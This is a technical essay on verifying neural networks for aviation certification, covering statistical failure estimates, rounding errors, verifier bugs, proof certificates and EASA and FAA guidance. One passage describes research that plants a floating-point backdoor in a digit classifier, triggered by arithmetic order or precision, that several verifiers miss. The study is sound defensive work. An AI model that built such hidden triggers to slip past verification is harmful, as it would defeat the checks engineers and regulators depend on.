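The researchers had 3,488 real images for the final test, none of which the developers had seen. The images came from only nine flights, and images from the same flight resemble one another. If all the images were independent, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.09%. If only the flights are independent, nine flights without a failure would show, at the same confidence, only that failures occur on fewer than about 28% of flights. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure, so the researchers used a flight simulator.

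*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that fits a statistical model of where the network fails and uses it to choose the next simulations. Some simulations test conditions where the model is uncertain, some trace the boundary between success and failure, and some sample likely failures. To estimate the probability of failure, the algorithm weights the predicted failures by how often each condition is expected to occur in service. In 999 simulations it found 571 failures, while ordinary random sampling would have found about six.

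The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, or 58 times the permitted rate. In Durand and colleagues' illustration, the applicant could respond by switching the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the target. The certification team could also describe the general kinds of failure to the developers but withhold the failed images, so that the developers cannot train the network on them.

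The figure of 0.0058 is weaker evidence than a 95% limit. Moss and colleagues give a confidence-interval formula only for systems with random behaviour, and this network always gives the same output for the same image. The simulations also test single images, so the figure is the chance of missing the runway at one random moment, not the chance of a failed approach.

Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed operating conditions, and the two papers assume different ones. Moss and colleagues place about 5% of detections beyond 2 nautical miles, while Durand and colleagues place about 18% there. If switching the detector off beyond that distance solves the problem, nearly all the failures must lie there, so the estimates should differ considerably. Yet both papers report 0.0058. Moss and colleagues say it came from 333 rounds, while Durand and colleagues say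 33. An applicant would have to resolve these discrepancies before using the number.

Both papers say that the work was supplementing the US certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

### Does a statistical guarantee count as provability?

The DEEL wording supports counting probabilistic guarantees as provability, because probability theory is a field of mathematics and a property can itself be a rate, such as "the network misses fewer than one runway in 10,000". Delseny and colleagues include a generalisation bound among their examples of *a posteriori* provability, and they consider it appropriate in some cases to prove robustness with probability 1 − ε.

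Certification practice offers some support for probabilistic guarantees. Authorities set numerical limits on failure rates, and engineers use statistics to estimate hardware failure rates. Aircraft positioning systems use Kalman filters, which combine uncertain measurements into a statistical estimate. Delseny and colleagues explain that engineers justify these filters with both mathematics and tests, under a detailed standard for that one function. However, the filters rely on physical models and a well-studied environment, which a pedestrian detector lacks.

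Aviation's soundness criterion supports the opposite conclusion, because a test at 95% confidence sometimes approves a network that exceeds the limit. The result could be restated as "this test approves such a network at most 5% of the time", which is always true but describes the test, not the network that an authority needs to know about. If a company tests 100 networks that all slightly exceed the limit, about five will pass even though none is acceptable.

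Counting such results as provability would also make provability harder to distinguish from testability, because almost any test campaign could then qualify with an added confidence calculation.

The chance of an unlucky sample is a smaller weakness than it looks. To reduce it from 5% to one in a billion, engineers need only about seven times as many tests without a failure. It is much harder to ensure that the samples represent real use, and here the methods differ:

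| Guarantee | Can the conclusion be false if all assumptions hold? | Source of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone, never-underestimating or Lipschitz network | no | none needed |
| Smoothing certificate | yes, with probability at most α | a random-number generator |
| No failures in n tests | yes, with probability at most 5% | conditions meant to match real use |
| Bayesian safety validation of a fixed network | yes, with no stated probability | a simulator and assumed conditions |

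A smoothing certifier generates its own noise, so its certificate doesn't depend on assumptions about future weather or runways. With α at one in a billion, the certificate is still unsound in aviation's strict sense, but the risk of an unlucky sample is negligible compared with the risk of software bugs. A failure rate estimated from road or flight tests, however, may be wrong by any amount if conditions change, no matter how small α is.

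The DEEL definition uses one word for all these results, so readers can't tell them apart unless a probabilistic guarantee states its probability and where the samples came from. Delseny and colleagues similarly write that any probabilistic assessment must state how it interprets its probabilities. A reviewer can assess the claim "robust within 0.99, with at most a 0.1% chance of error from the noise samples", but "provably robust" omits the probability and the sampling, which most need checking.

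## How a mathematically sound result can fail for the deployed system

Most of the guarantees described so far are theorems about a network that calculates with real numbers. The network on board an aircraft calculates with rounded numbers, so its outputs differ slightly, and the theorem may not hold for it even if the proof is correct. The verifier that produced the proof may also have a bug, and the network may change between verification and installation.

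### Rounding depends on the order of addition

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. This is enough for every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but just above that only even numbers fit. The sum 1 + 2²⁴ falls halfway between two of them, and the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic, therefore,

(1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ = 0

1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) = 1

With real numbers both results are 1. In 64-bit arithmetic the same thing happens at 2⁵³.

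Each unit in a network adds up many products. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed at once. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next. *TAO* (2025) lists another source of variation, merging several operations into one. The same weights and the same input can therefore give slightly different outputs.

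Rounding can also break a property within a single activation function. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic it always rises with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for x = 15.0000029. A monotone network that used SoftSign would lose its guarantee, because the proof assumes that the activation function never decreases.

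### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output of the real-number network. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, whatever order the hardware performs the operations in. The paper proves that interval analysis, zonotopes and linear bounds can all be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

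In one of their constructions, a unit adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. If the computer adds them in that order, every intermediate result fits the 32-bit format exactly, and the answer is 512. An interval analyser that follows the same order also gets exactly 512, because there is no rounding error. But if the computer starts with 2²⁴, each 1 is lost to rounding as it is added, and the answer is 0. The analyser's result, although correct for real numbers, is then wrong for that computer.

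Interval analysis is practically sound if it follows the computer's actual order of operations, precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the analyser needs to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Sorting the numbers by size does not always find them, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard.

To test whether an attacker could exploit the gap, they then added units that detect how the computer does arithmetic to a network that recognises handwritten digits. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The result switches a backdoor on or off. The network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly with the backdoor off and 0.11% with it on.

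Some of the backdoors responded to the precision and others to the order of addition. The researchers ran the order-sensitive ones in eight environments, each combining one of two software libraries, an ordinary or graphics processor, and batches of one or ten images. They also tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the networks. The verifiers included DeepPoly, DeepZ and β-CROWN, one of the methods behind the winner of the recent verification competitions. A verifier passed only if it detected the backdoor for each of 100 test images.

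| What switches the backdoor on | Environments where it came on | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | all with the chosen precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder to detect | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest to detect | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The four configurations that caught the harder backdoor were DeepPoly, DeepZ and extensions of each. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since these methods missed the hardest one. Ordinary testing could also miss the easy backdoor. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, it activated when the network processed one image at a time but not when it processed ten. An engineer who tested in batches of ten would have measured 98.11% accuracy for a network that is almost always wrong on single images.

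The hardest backdoor never activated, so it is weaker evidence of danger. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should detect it anyway, because it is very hard to work out every order of operations that a complex environment might use. They do not offer a practically sound verifier.

### Rounding without an attacker

Ordinary networks seem much less vulnerable. Using the formally verified certifier described earlier, Murray found some false certificates for three normally trained image classifiers, but the two images that disproved each one were at most about two millionths apart, far too close to matter in practice. In 16-bit arithmetic the distances reached about 0.009. At the usual distances, Murray found false certificates only after altering the weights. The alteration affected the other two networks more than the digit network, and Murray refuted 2.5% of the certificates for pictures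 of clothing and 7.9% for colour photographs. A manufacturer that trains its own network therefore faces less risk from rounding than one that buys a network from a supplier it does not trust.

Researchers had known about such failures for several years. According to Murray, Jia and Rinard were the first to show that rounding in a network can lead to false certificates. In 2021 they looked for images whose distance from the point where the label changes was almost exactly the certified distance. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that exploit numerical errors inside the verifier. In 2024 Jin and colleagues showed that rounding in a certifier's calculation can inflate the certified radius, and found misclassified images between the correct radius and the inflated one.

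### Allowing for rounding errors

The Lipschitz certifier described earlier requires the margin to exceed L × ε, where L is the Lipschitz bound and ε the distance to certify. A larger L would not solve the rounding problem, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's method therefore keeps L and adds two allowances:

margin > L × ε + E₁ + E₂

E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ limits it at every other input within ε.

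The allowances start from a standard bound on the error in a sum of n products. In 32-bit arithmetic, for moderate n, the error is at most about n/2²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. This bound holds for any order of addition. For the 514 numbers in the sum above, the bound is about 1,028, which covers both 512 and 0. But Murray's machine-checked proof assumes one particular order, and the theory does not cover merged operations or hardware that departs from standard floating-point rules.

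The cost varies greatly between networks. This table gives the share of test images that were both correctly labelled and certified:

| Images | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for 32-bit rounding | Also using measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Colour photographs | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The measurements come from running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment. They show the actual rounding errors at a given input, which are often much smaller than the worst case. With 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing. It also certified nothing on the three altered networks at the usual distances, which is the safe result.

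Murray compared the method with a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. When both assumed exact arithmetic, DeepPoly certified 41.26% of the colour photographs, more than Murray's method. When DeepPoly allowed for 32-bit rounding, it certified only 3.00%, even though Murray had set it to count only part of the rounding error. DeepPoly adds an allowance for every product in its analysis, and these allowances build up from layer to layer.

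### Whole numbers and verified code

Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another route to practical soundness. A fixed-point network stores its values as whole-number multiples of a small step. Adding whole numbers is exact as long as the totals fit, so the order of addition does not affect the result. Rounding occurs only at known places, such as after a multiplication, and engineers can limit its size. But they have to verify the converted network rather than the original, accept any loss of accuracy from the coarser numbers, and show that no total goes out of range. A value that does not fit can wrap round, as 1 became −1 in the earlier 8-bit example.

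Engineers can also keep the order of the additions fixed. *TAO* describes libraries that do this, but notes that they reduce performance and take considerable engineering work.

A more direct approach is to verify the network's code, including its floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 C programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew most of the correct answers in advance, from testing every possible input or from how they had built the program. On average, the verifiers gave correct answers for 11% of the programs, wrong answers for 3% and no answer for the rest, so about a fifth of the answers they gave were wrong. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Many of the programs call standard mathematical functions that the verifiers did not fully support, but supplying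 the code for those functions made little difference.

### Bugs in the verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and a false proof is hard to notice. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs of every property in a vision transformer benchmark. No other tool found a counterexample, so comparing the tools' results did not reveal a problem. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of the way Marabou used an external solver.

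To catch such errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks with known counterexamples. They chose random points and, for half of them, picked a nearby input for the network to mislabel. The other half had no planted mistakes, so that a developer could not pass by treating every property as false. They trained each network to make the planted mistakes while resisting attacks everywhere else. They then ran much stronger attacks and discarded every planted counterexample that these found, which left 206 in 26 small networks. In the two networks where they measured it, a typical counterexample lay less than a thousandth from the point where the label becomes correct again, which helps explain why attacks miss them.

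Any proof of one of the 206 false properties must come from a bug. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each produced ten false proofs in one of its two search modes and fewer in the other. The 2023 version of Marabou produced 29. The 2024 version of Marabou and PyRAT produced none, although neither could handle the vision transformers.

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library both used to calculate bounds. For layers that replace each small patch of an image with its average, the library assumed that neighbouring patches touch without overlapping. It gave wrong bounds without warning when patches overlapped or had gaps between them. Its developers have fixed the bug. When two verifiers share a library, their agreement is weak evidence that a property holds. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial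 optimiser.

Rounding sometimes makes it hard to tell whether a verifier was wrong. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition adopted a stricter rule on counterexamples in 2026 because a numerical tolerance changes the property being checked. One tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the relaxed one. They now run every proposed counterexample in one fixed software environment. In the longer term, they want the competition to require a checkable proof with each claim that a property holds.

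### Certificates that a simpler program can check

A certificate records a verifier's reasoning so that a separate, simpler program can check it. Suppose a solver reports that the output of the example network, y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), always stays below 1.1 for x from −1 to 1. For x from 0 to 1, the network computes y = x. A violation would have to satisfy these conditions:

- x ≤ 1
- y − x ≤ 0
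- −y ≤ −1.1

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible. For x from −1 to 0, the network computes y = −x, so the conditions are −x ≤ 1, y + x ≤ 0 and −y ≤ −1.1. Adding these gives the same contradiction.

The certificate consists of the split at 0 and a list of multipliers for each part. Here every multiplier is 1, because we added each condition once. In general, the conditions have the form Av ≤ b, where v contains the variables. The multipliers λ prove that no solution exists if

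λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0

The checker in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests these three conditions. The first ensures that no inequality changes direction, the second that all the variables cancel, and the third that the remaining inequality is false. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints of this kind have no solution. A solver may take a long time to find them, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker must also confirm that the parts cover the whole input range and that the constraints describe the network correctly.

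*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes certificates made of fractions, which a program can check in exact arithmetic even if the solver used floating point. A faulty solver could waste time or fail to find a proof, but the checker would reject a false proof.

The main drawback is size, since the certificate needs a contradiction for every part of the search, and there may be a huge number of parts. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues remove facts that the solver learned but did not need. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and checking 30% to 88% faster, but added 7% to 20% to the verification time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a proof in two parts. One shows that the property holds for a smaller network,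 and the other shows that the smaller network over-approximates the original. Using a smaller network should shorten the proof, but this work is still in progress.

The checker can have bugs too, so researchers have begun to prove checkers correct. Marabou's original checker was an ordinary C++ program. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement with a machine-checked proof that its core is correct, including its use of the Farkas lemma. The developers had to change the data structures and much of the algorithm to make the proof possible. The new checker also avoids floating-point errors.

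In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) modelled the component of the verifier VERAPAK that divides up the input range, and used Dafny to prove that it works correctly and always finishes. The proof does not cover the analysis programs that users can plug into VERAPAK.

The gap that Szász and colleagues found remains even with a certificate and a verified checker. If the conditions describe a network with exact arithmetic, a perfect certificate proves a theorem about that network, and the deployed one may still behave differently. The description can also be wrong in simpler ways: George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean* that a certificate may be valid for a network that pads the edges of an image differently from the deployed one. In TorchLean, engineers define a network once, in Lean, and the software uses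 that definition both to run the network and to check certificates from outside tools. Engineers can interpret the definition with exact or rounded numbers. The proofs do not cover programs for graphics processors.

### Qualifying a verification tool

Qualifying a tool means showing that it is dependable enough to produce certification evidence. DO-330, another RTCA document, explains how to organise the evidence about the tool. In the work mentioned earlier, NASA paid for two studies that simulated qualifying formal-methods tools.

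Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa worked with the model checker Kind 2 to look for obstacles to qualifying such tools and propose ways around them. They also examined whether a model checker could produce certificates, so that engineers would qualify the certificate checker instead of the model checker. Developers could then improve the model checker without qualifying it again, as long as the certificates kept the same form.

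Kestrel Technology led the other study, with Honeywell and the research company SIFT. They simulated the qualification of the model checker Java PathFinder and of CodeHawk, which uses abstract interpretation. According to NASA, they also assessed theoretical problems with soundness in three categories of tools and studied how to reduce the risk of using several tools in a chain. Neural-network verifiers often form such chains, as the errors traced to auto_LiRPA show. NASA published the case-study materials from both studies as a guide for manufacturers and authorities. Because the qualifications were simulated, they do not establish that an authority would accept any of these tools on a real project.

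### From source code to the executable

A proof about source code applies to the executable only if the compiler has preserved the property. Brown and colleagues describe aviation guidance, then in draft, that made verifying the translation from source code to executable a separate objective. Engineers must meet it if they want their analysis of the source code to count as evidence about the executable. The rule has a parallel in testing, where engineers use source-code coverage to judge tests of the executable.

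Engineers can meet the objective by examining the compiler's output, as Airbus does, or could rely on a compiler with a correctness proof, such as CompCert. They might also avoid the problem by analysing the executable itself, treating its machine code as the formal model. The analysis must then model each instruction as the processor executes it. Brown and colleagues thought formal analysis could replace tests for some properties of the executable, such as how much memory its stack uses or how long it can take to run.

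A trained network usually goes through more conversions than ordinary software. Engineers may export it from the training program to the ONNX exchange format, translate it into C, and compile the C for a particular processor. George and colleagues note that some export tools record only the operations that occur in one run, so they can miss a branch that the run did not take. An ONNX file also may not fix the order of additions.

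Manino and colleagues saw properties change in this way when they converted networks from ONNX to C. They also converted 208 properties for which other tools had found counterexamples. For two of these, none of the known counterexamples still worked in the C version. Conversion could also create a new violation. EASA's guidance therefore has an objective for model conversion, in addition to the aviation rule about compilers.

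### What each method leaves to trust

The trusted base of a result consists of the tools, hardware and assumptions that must be right for it to hold. Every method needs a property that expresses what the engineers want, a faithful conversion to the deployed program, and a computer that works as its description says, which was Fetzer's point about physical machines. This table lists what else must be right:

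| Method | Rest of the trusted base |
|---|---|
| Deductive proof | The axioms, the definitions and the kernel that checks the proof |
| Model checking | The model checker and the model, including its account of the surroundings and any measured error rates |
| Abstract interpretation | The soundness proof for each abstract operation, the analyser's code and its treatment of rounding |
| Constraint solving without certificates | The translation into conditions, the solver and any libraries it uses |
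| Constraint solving with certificates | The translation into conditions and the certificate checker |
| Guarantee by design | The proof about the design, and the check that the trained network obeys its constraints |
| Statistical guarantee | The calculation, the source of the samples and, for test results, their match to real use |

A deductive proof can leave more to trust than another method would. A small kernel checks Murray's theory of rounding, but anyone who relies on the resulting certificates must also trust roughly 2,000 lines of unverified Python and several axioms about matrices. A constraint solver with a verified certificate checker could have a smaller trusted base, even if nobody had examined the solver's code.

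## Whether certification should use the broad definition

A solver with a verified certificate checker can leave less to trust than a deductive proof, so an authority has little reason to rank evidence by whether it looks like a proof. The argument for using the broad definition in certification has four premises:

1. Certification needs evidence about cases that tests do not reach.
2. A deductive proof is good evidence about those cases because it is sound and covers all of them, whatever its form.
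3. Model checking, abstract interpretation and exact search can also be sound and cover every case.
4. Trained networks rarely have deductive proofs that a person can read.

Certification authorities should give credit for any sound method that covers every case in the stated property. Giving credit means accepting a result in place of other evidence, such as part of a test campaign, which is much less than approving the system.

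A shortage of one kind of evidence is no reason to trust another kind, so the fourth premise does not directly support the conclusion. It does show what a narrow rule would exclude. For the example network, the proof by cases and the solver's search through on/off patterns both establish y ≤ 1 for every x, so it would be odd to credit only the first. With 300 units, the solver's result may be the only one available.

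Aviation already accepts the argument for a broad definition in ordinary software, since DO-333 recognises three categories of formal analysis. The open questions are how much certification credit such analysis should earn for learned systems and how to treat methods that fit none of the categories. Engineers use the labels loosely. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, classifies an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network as "model checking", although the tool, Marabou, is a constraint solver. If the argument for a broad definition is right, the label doesn't matter as long as the applicant can show soundness and coverage.

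### Two objectives in EASA's guidance

Under objective LM-13 of EASA's 2024 guidance, an applicant verifies that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions. EASA expects the evidence to be mostly test cases, including snow or fog for a camera, out-of-distribution inputs (ones unlike the training data), and inputs designed to mislead the network. It calls formal methods a "promising" means of compliance but says that, in the current state of research, they "appear to be limited to local evaluations".

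The guidance suggests using an optimiser, such as a mixed-integer solver, to search for inputs that fool the network. Developers can then add these inputs to the training data and retrain. This is useful, but it relies on the solver's counterexamples, not its proofs. Developers could use an unsound tool instead, because anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network.

The remark about local evaluations is fair for networks that process images but too sweeping for networks with only a few inputs. Some of the ACAS Xu properties cover large regions, and Clavière's method aims to cover a whole domain. A neighbouring objective, LM-12, concerns stability over the entire operational design domain. A proof for a small network would suit that objective well, but EASA suggests verification cases as evidence and does not mention formal methods.

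Objective IMP-06 covers converting a trained model into the program that runs on the aircraft. The applicant lists the properties that the conversion should preserve and verifies that it has not harmed them. EASA expects this to require "specific verification methods (e.g. formal methods)", so formal methods are the leading example but not strictly a requirement. The introduction to the same part of the guidance also allows an analysis of the implementation, or a check that the original and converted models give the same results on the same test data.

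Comparing test results can miss a serious change. When the example network runs in the 8-bit format described earlier, it gives the correct output at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, but at −1 it outputs 0 instead of 1. A comparison on only the first three inputs would miss this error, but a verifier that examined every input would find it.

Suppose a verifier proves that the two versions never differ by more than τ. Any proof about the trained network then carries over with an allowance:

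- If the trained network's output never exceeds c, the converted network's output never exceeds c + τ.
- If the winning label leads every other label by more than 2τ, the converted network gives the same label, because the winner can lose at most τ and a competitor can gain at most τ.

With τ = 0.01, a proof that y ≤ 1 for the original network guarantees only y ≤ 1.01 for the converted one. If the requirement is y ≤ 1, the engineers have to verify the converted network directly.

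The property in IMP-06 is unusually easy to state because the trained network serves as the reference. Engineers can write "the two versions differ by at most τ" for a pedestrian detector without defining a pedestrian. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification tools, had no well-defined syntax and could not express properties that involve more than one network, such as this one. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and supports several networks. Proving the property for a large detector is still difficult.

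### The bearing-life study

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a real application in the ForMuLA project (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), which reported in April 2023. The application was a neural network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last, and maintenance staff on the ground use the estimates. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the project used formal methods to examine stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and supporting statistical methods to assess data quality.

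Collins also contributed three versions of the network to the verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues describe three kinds of property for them:

| Property | What the engineers ask |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Does the estimate stay stable for inputs near a given point? |
| Monotonicity | Does the estimate respond correctly when input values shift steadily by 5% to 20% from a given point? |
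| If-then | If the inputs lie in certain ranges, does the estimate lie in the expected range? |

The first two properties are local. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) replaced each global property with a set of local properties around the points in the test data, wrote these as linear constraints and gave them to an existing verifier. They combined abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulations to look for violations.

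They did not establish how closely the local properties approximate the global one, leaving that for future work. A set of local proofs can miss a failure outside the regions they cover. Suppose an engineer checks y ≤ 0.9 for the example network around −0.5, 0 and 0.5, allowing x to move by up to 0.25. All three proofs succeed, and together they cover every x from −0.75 to 0.75, but the property fails when x is above 0.9 or below −0.9. The proofs cover far more inputs than three tests would, but concluding from them that the property holds everywhere is still an inference from samples.

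EASA concluded that formal methods can help meet some of its key certification objectives, but the tools need further development to handle larger networks. It deliberately recommended no specific method or tool. That fits the broad definition, under which an applicant has to justify a method by what it guarantees.

### Standards and rules in late 2026

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in July 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It lists solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking among these methods, and allows for three outcomes: a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion (ISO/IEC, 2023). Aviation similarly accepts methods that sometimes reach no conclusion. A draft of the standard's next part treats statistical methods as a complement to formal ones. Another draft, ISO/IEC 42119-3 on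 testing AI systems, names theorem proving, model checking and symbolic analysis as formal methods. Only model checking appears in both lists, which is a good reason to define acceptable methods by their guarantees and not by name.

None of this is aviation law. In November 2025, EASA proposed general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics (NPA 2025-07). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply these standards to individual areas of aviation. The terms of the rulemaking task, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on the 2024 guidance, so LM-13 and IMP-06 are a reasonable guide to how the final rules will treat formal methods.

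Industry is writing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies responsible, aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE has scheduled a report with supporting information for June 2027.

In Cofer's 2023 outline of the standard, engineers would verify a trained model's generalisation, stability and robustness to show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. Cofer thought that simple networks with a few bounded sensor inputs might meet even the strictest assurance level. The applicant could justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, "traditional mathematical reasoning" or extremely dense data.

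The last option qualifies as a mathematical guarantee only if something limits how the network can behave between data points. In the earlier example, 11 test results and a Lipschitz bound of 2 proved that y ≤ 1.1 everywhere. Without the bound, those results would prove nothing about untested inputs.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual applications towards general standards, while EASA started with the standards. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes the FAA's 2024 roadmap, which has seven principles. They include using existing aviation methods unless they are clearly insufficient and beginning with less critical functions, but none prescribes a verification technique. For novel cases, the FAA and the applicant agree on a means of compliance in a document called an issue paper.

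Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function is at level D, the second-lowest, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins initially submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain, details of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper setting out how this kind of evidence could satisfy the requirements.

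Formal proofs were not on that list, and they may not be needed at level D. Cofer points out that engineers can treat software at this level as a "black box", testing it against its requirements without examining it for unintended functions. The argument's first premise is therefore weak for such systems. It is much stronger at levels A and B, but EASA's 2024 guidance does not yet accept machine learning there, and authorities have so far gained their experience mostly with systems for which proofs matter least.

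### Does "provable" oversell a small neighbourhood?

A manufacturer could prove that a detector is locally robust around 1,000 images and advertise it as "provably robust". Many readers would think the detector resists every disturbance it will meet, but the proofs cover only small changes to those 1,000 images.

The gap grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose each input runs from −1 to 1 and each proof covers a box that extends 0.2 in every direction from a test point. Five boxes cover the whole range of one input, but covering ten inputs takes 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, so 1,000 boxes cover at most about 0.01% of the domain. For images, the share is too small to be informative. Volume is a poor measure there because most combinations of pixels look like static that no camera will produce, but nobody has a good replacement.

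This objection to the way people use "provable" is serious, but it applies equally to deductive proof. A proof by hand that a network is robust within 0.2 of one image would cover no more than a solver's proof of the same property. Requiring the applicant to state the property, the range and the number of points every time would help, but restricting the definition to deduction would not.

The size of the neighbourhood can also be useful in itself. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), from Thales and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, used Marabou to measure how far the inputs of a satellite's fault-detection networks can move before the output becomes unstable. Engineers who know how noisy the sensors are can compare that distance with the noise. A radius of 0.05 is reassuring if the noise stays below 0.01, but of little use if the noise reaches 0.2.

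### Requirements that nobody can write down

The DEEL white paper by Delseny and colleagues lists the difficulty of expressing requirements such as "detect pedestrians" in mathematics as an open challenge. Every method needs a formal property to prove, so a broader definition of provability gives engineers more methods but doesn't make requirements like this one easier to formalize.

Engineers can partly avoid the problem by proving necessary conditions. For example, a pedestrian detector should not change its answer when one pixel becomes slightly brighter, and a bearing's estimated life should fall within a plausible range. A system that violates such a condition has a fault, but satisfying all of them does not establish that the system works, since a detector that never reports a pedestrian also never changes its answer.

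They can also move the definition to a place where the answer is known. Suppose a program R draws an image from a description s of a scene, including the position of every person. For a detector f, the requirement becomes:

f(R(s)) = "pedestrian" for every permitted scene s that contains one

This is a mathematical statement, because the scene description specifies whether a pedestrian is present. Cofer suggests a similar move from "pixel space" to "scenario space" when judging whether training data is complete. As with simulated tests, the guarantee covers only images the program can draw. Analysing R and f together would also be extremely demanding for realistic graphics.

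A third approach is to use learned components where a precise specification already exists. For ACAS Xu, the specification is the original table, and for the cruising-altitude network it is the slower algorithm that the network replaces. Cofer observes that engineers may be able to rule out unintended behaviour in functions like these, where the network merely saves memory or computing time. Neural networks are especially good at perception, but it is the hardest function to verify because the networks are large and the requirements unclear. Provability is therefore highest where aviation least needs machine learning, which limits the practical value of the broad definition but does not make the evidence less sound where engineers can get it.

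### Understanding and the solver's answer

The second premise is that the form of a proof adds nothing to its value as evidence. Someone might object that a good proof also explains why a property holds, whereas a solver may only report that it found no violation. Such an explanation has practical uses. For example, the one-line proof that the example network is never negative applies to any hidden-unit weights, so it still holds after retraining. The solver's proof that y ≤ 1 covers only one set of weights, so engineers must rerun the solver after any change.

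A person reading a proof may also notice contradictory assumptions, which would lead a solver to report that any property holds. Engineers can check for such contradictions by first using the solver to find at least one input that satisfies all the assumptions.

However, the objection also applies to many deductive proofs, which explain very little, as De Millo and colleagues complained in 1979. A proof that an AI agent assembles from thousands of small steps may be no easier to follow than a solver's search. If authorities required proofs to be understandable, they would have to reject these too.

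Engineers do learn from some solver results. In the Boeing study, Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. That counterexample shows a developer where to look, which a failed proof attempt might not.

EASA treats understanding as a separate requirement. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its guidance, engineers and auditors need enough explanation to trace and justify a model's behaviour, and users need enough to interpret its output. Where full insight may not be possible, EASA expects additional safety measures. Keeping the requirements separate seems better, because an authority can give full credit for a sound result and still ask for an explanation, and because a good explanation cannot make up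 for an unsound method.

### Counting properties

If the DEEL workgroup's degree of provability is a count of guaranteed properties, it is easy to inflate. Anyone who has proved y ≤ 1 has also proved y ≤ 2, y ≤ 3 and so on. An engineer could also divide the input range into 1,000 parts and report 1,000 proved properties instead of one.

A more sensible reading compares the sets of guaranteed properties directly. Network A is more provable than network B if every property guaranteed for B is also guaranteed for A, and A has at least one more. Consequences such as y ≤ 2 then add nothing, because any set that contains y ≤ 1 already includes them. But this comparison often can't rank two networks. If engineers have proved only y ≤ 1 for one network and only y ≥ 0 for another, neither is more provable.

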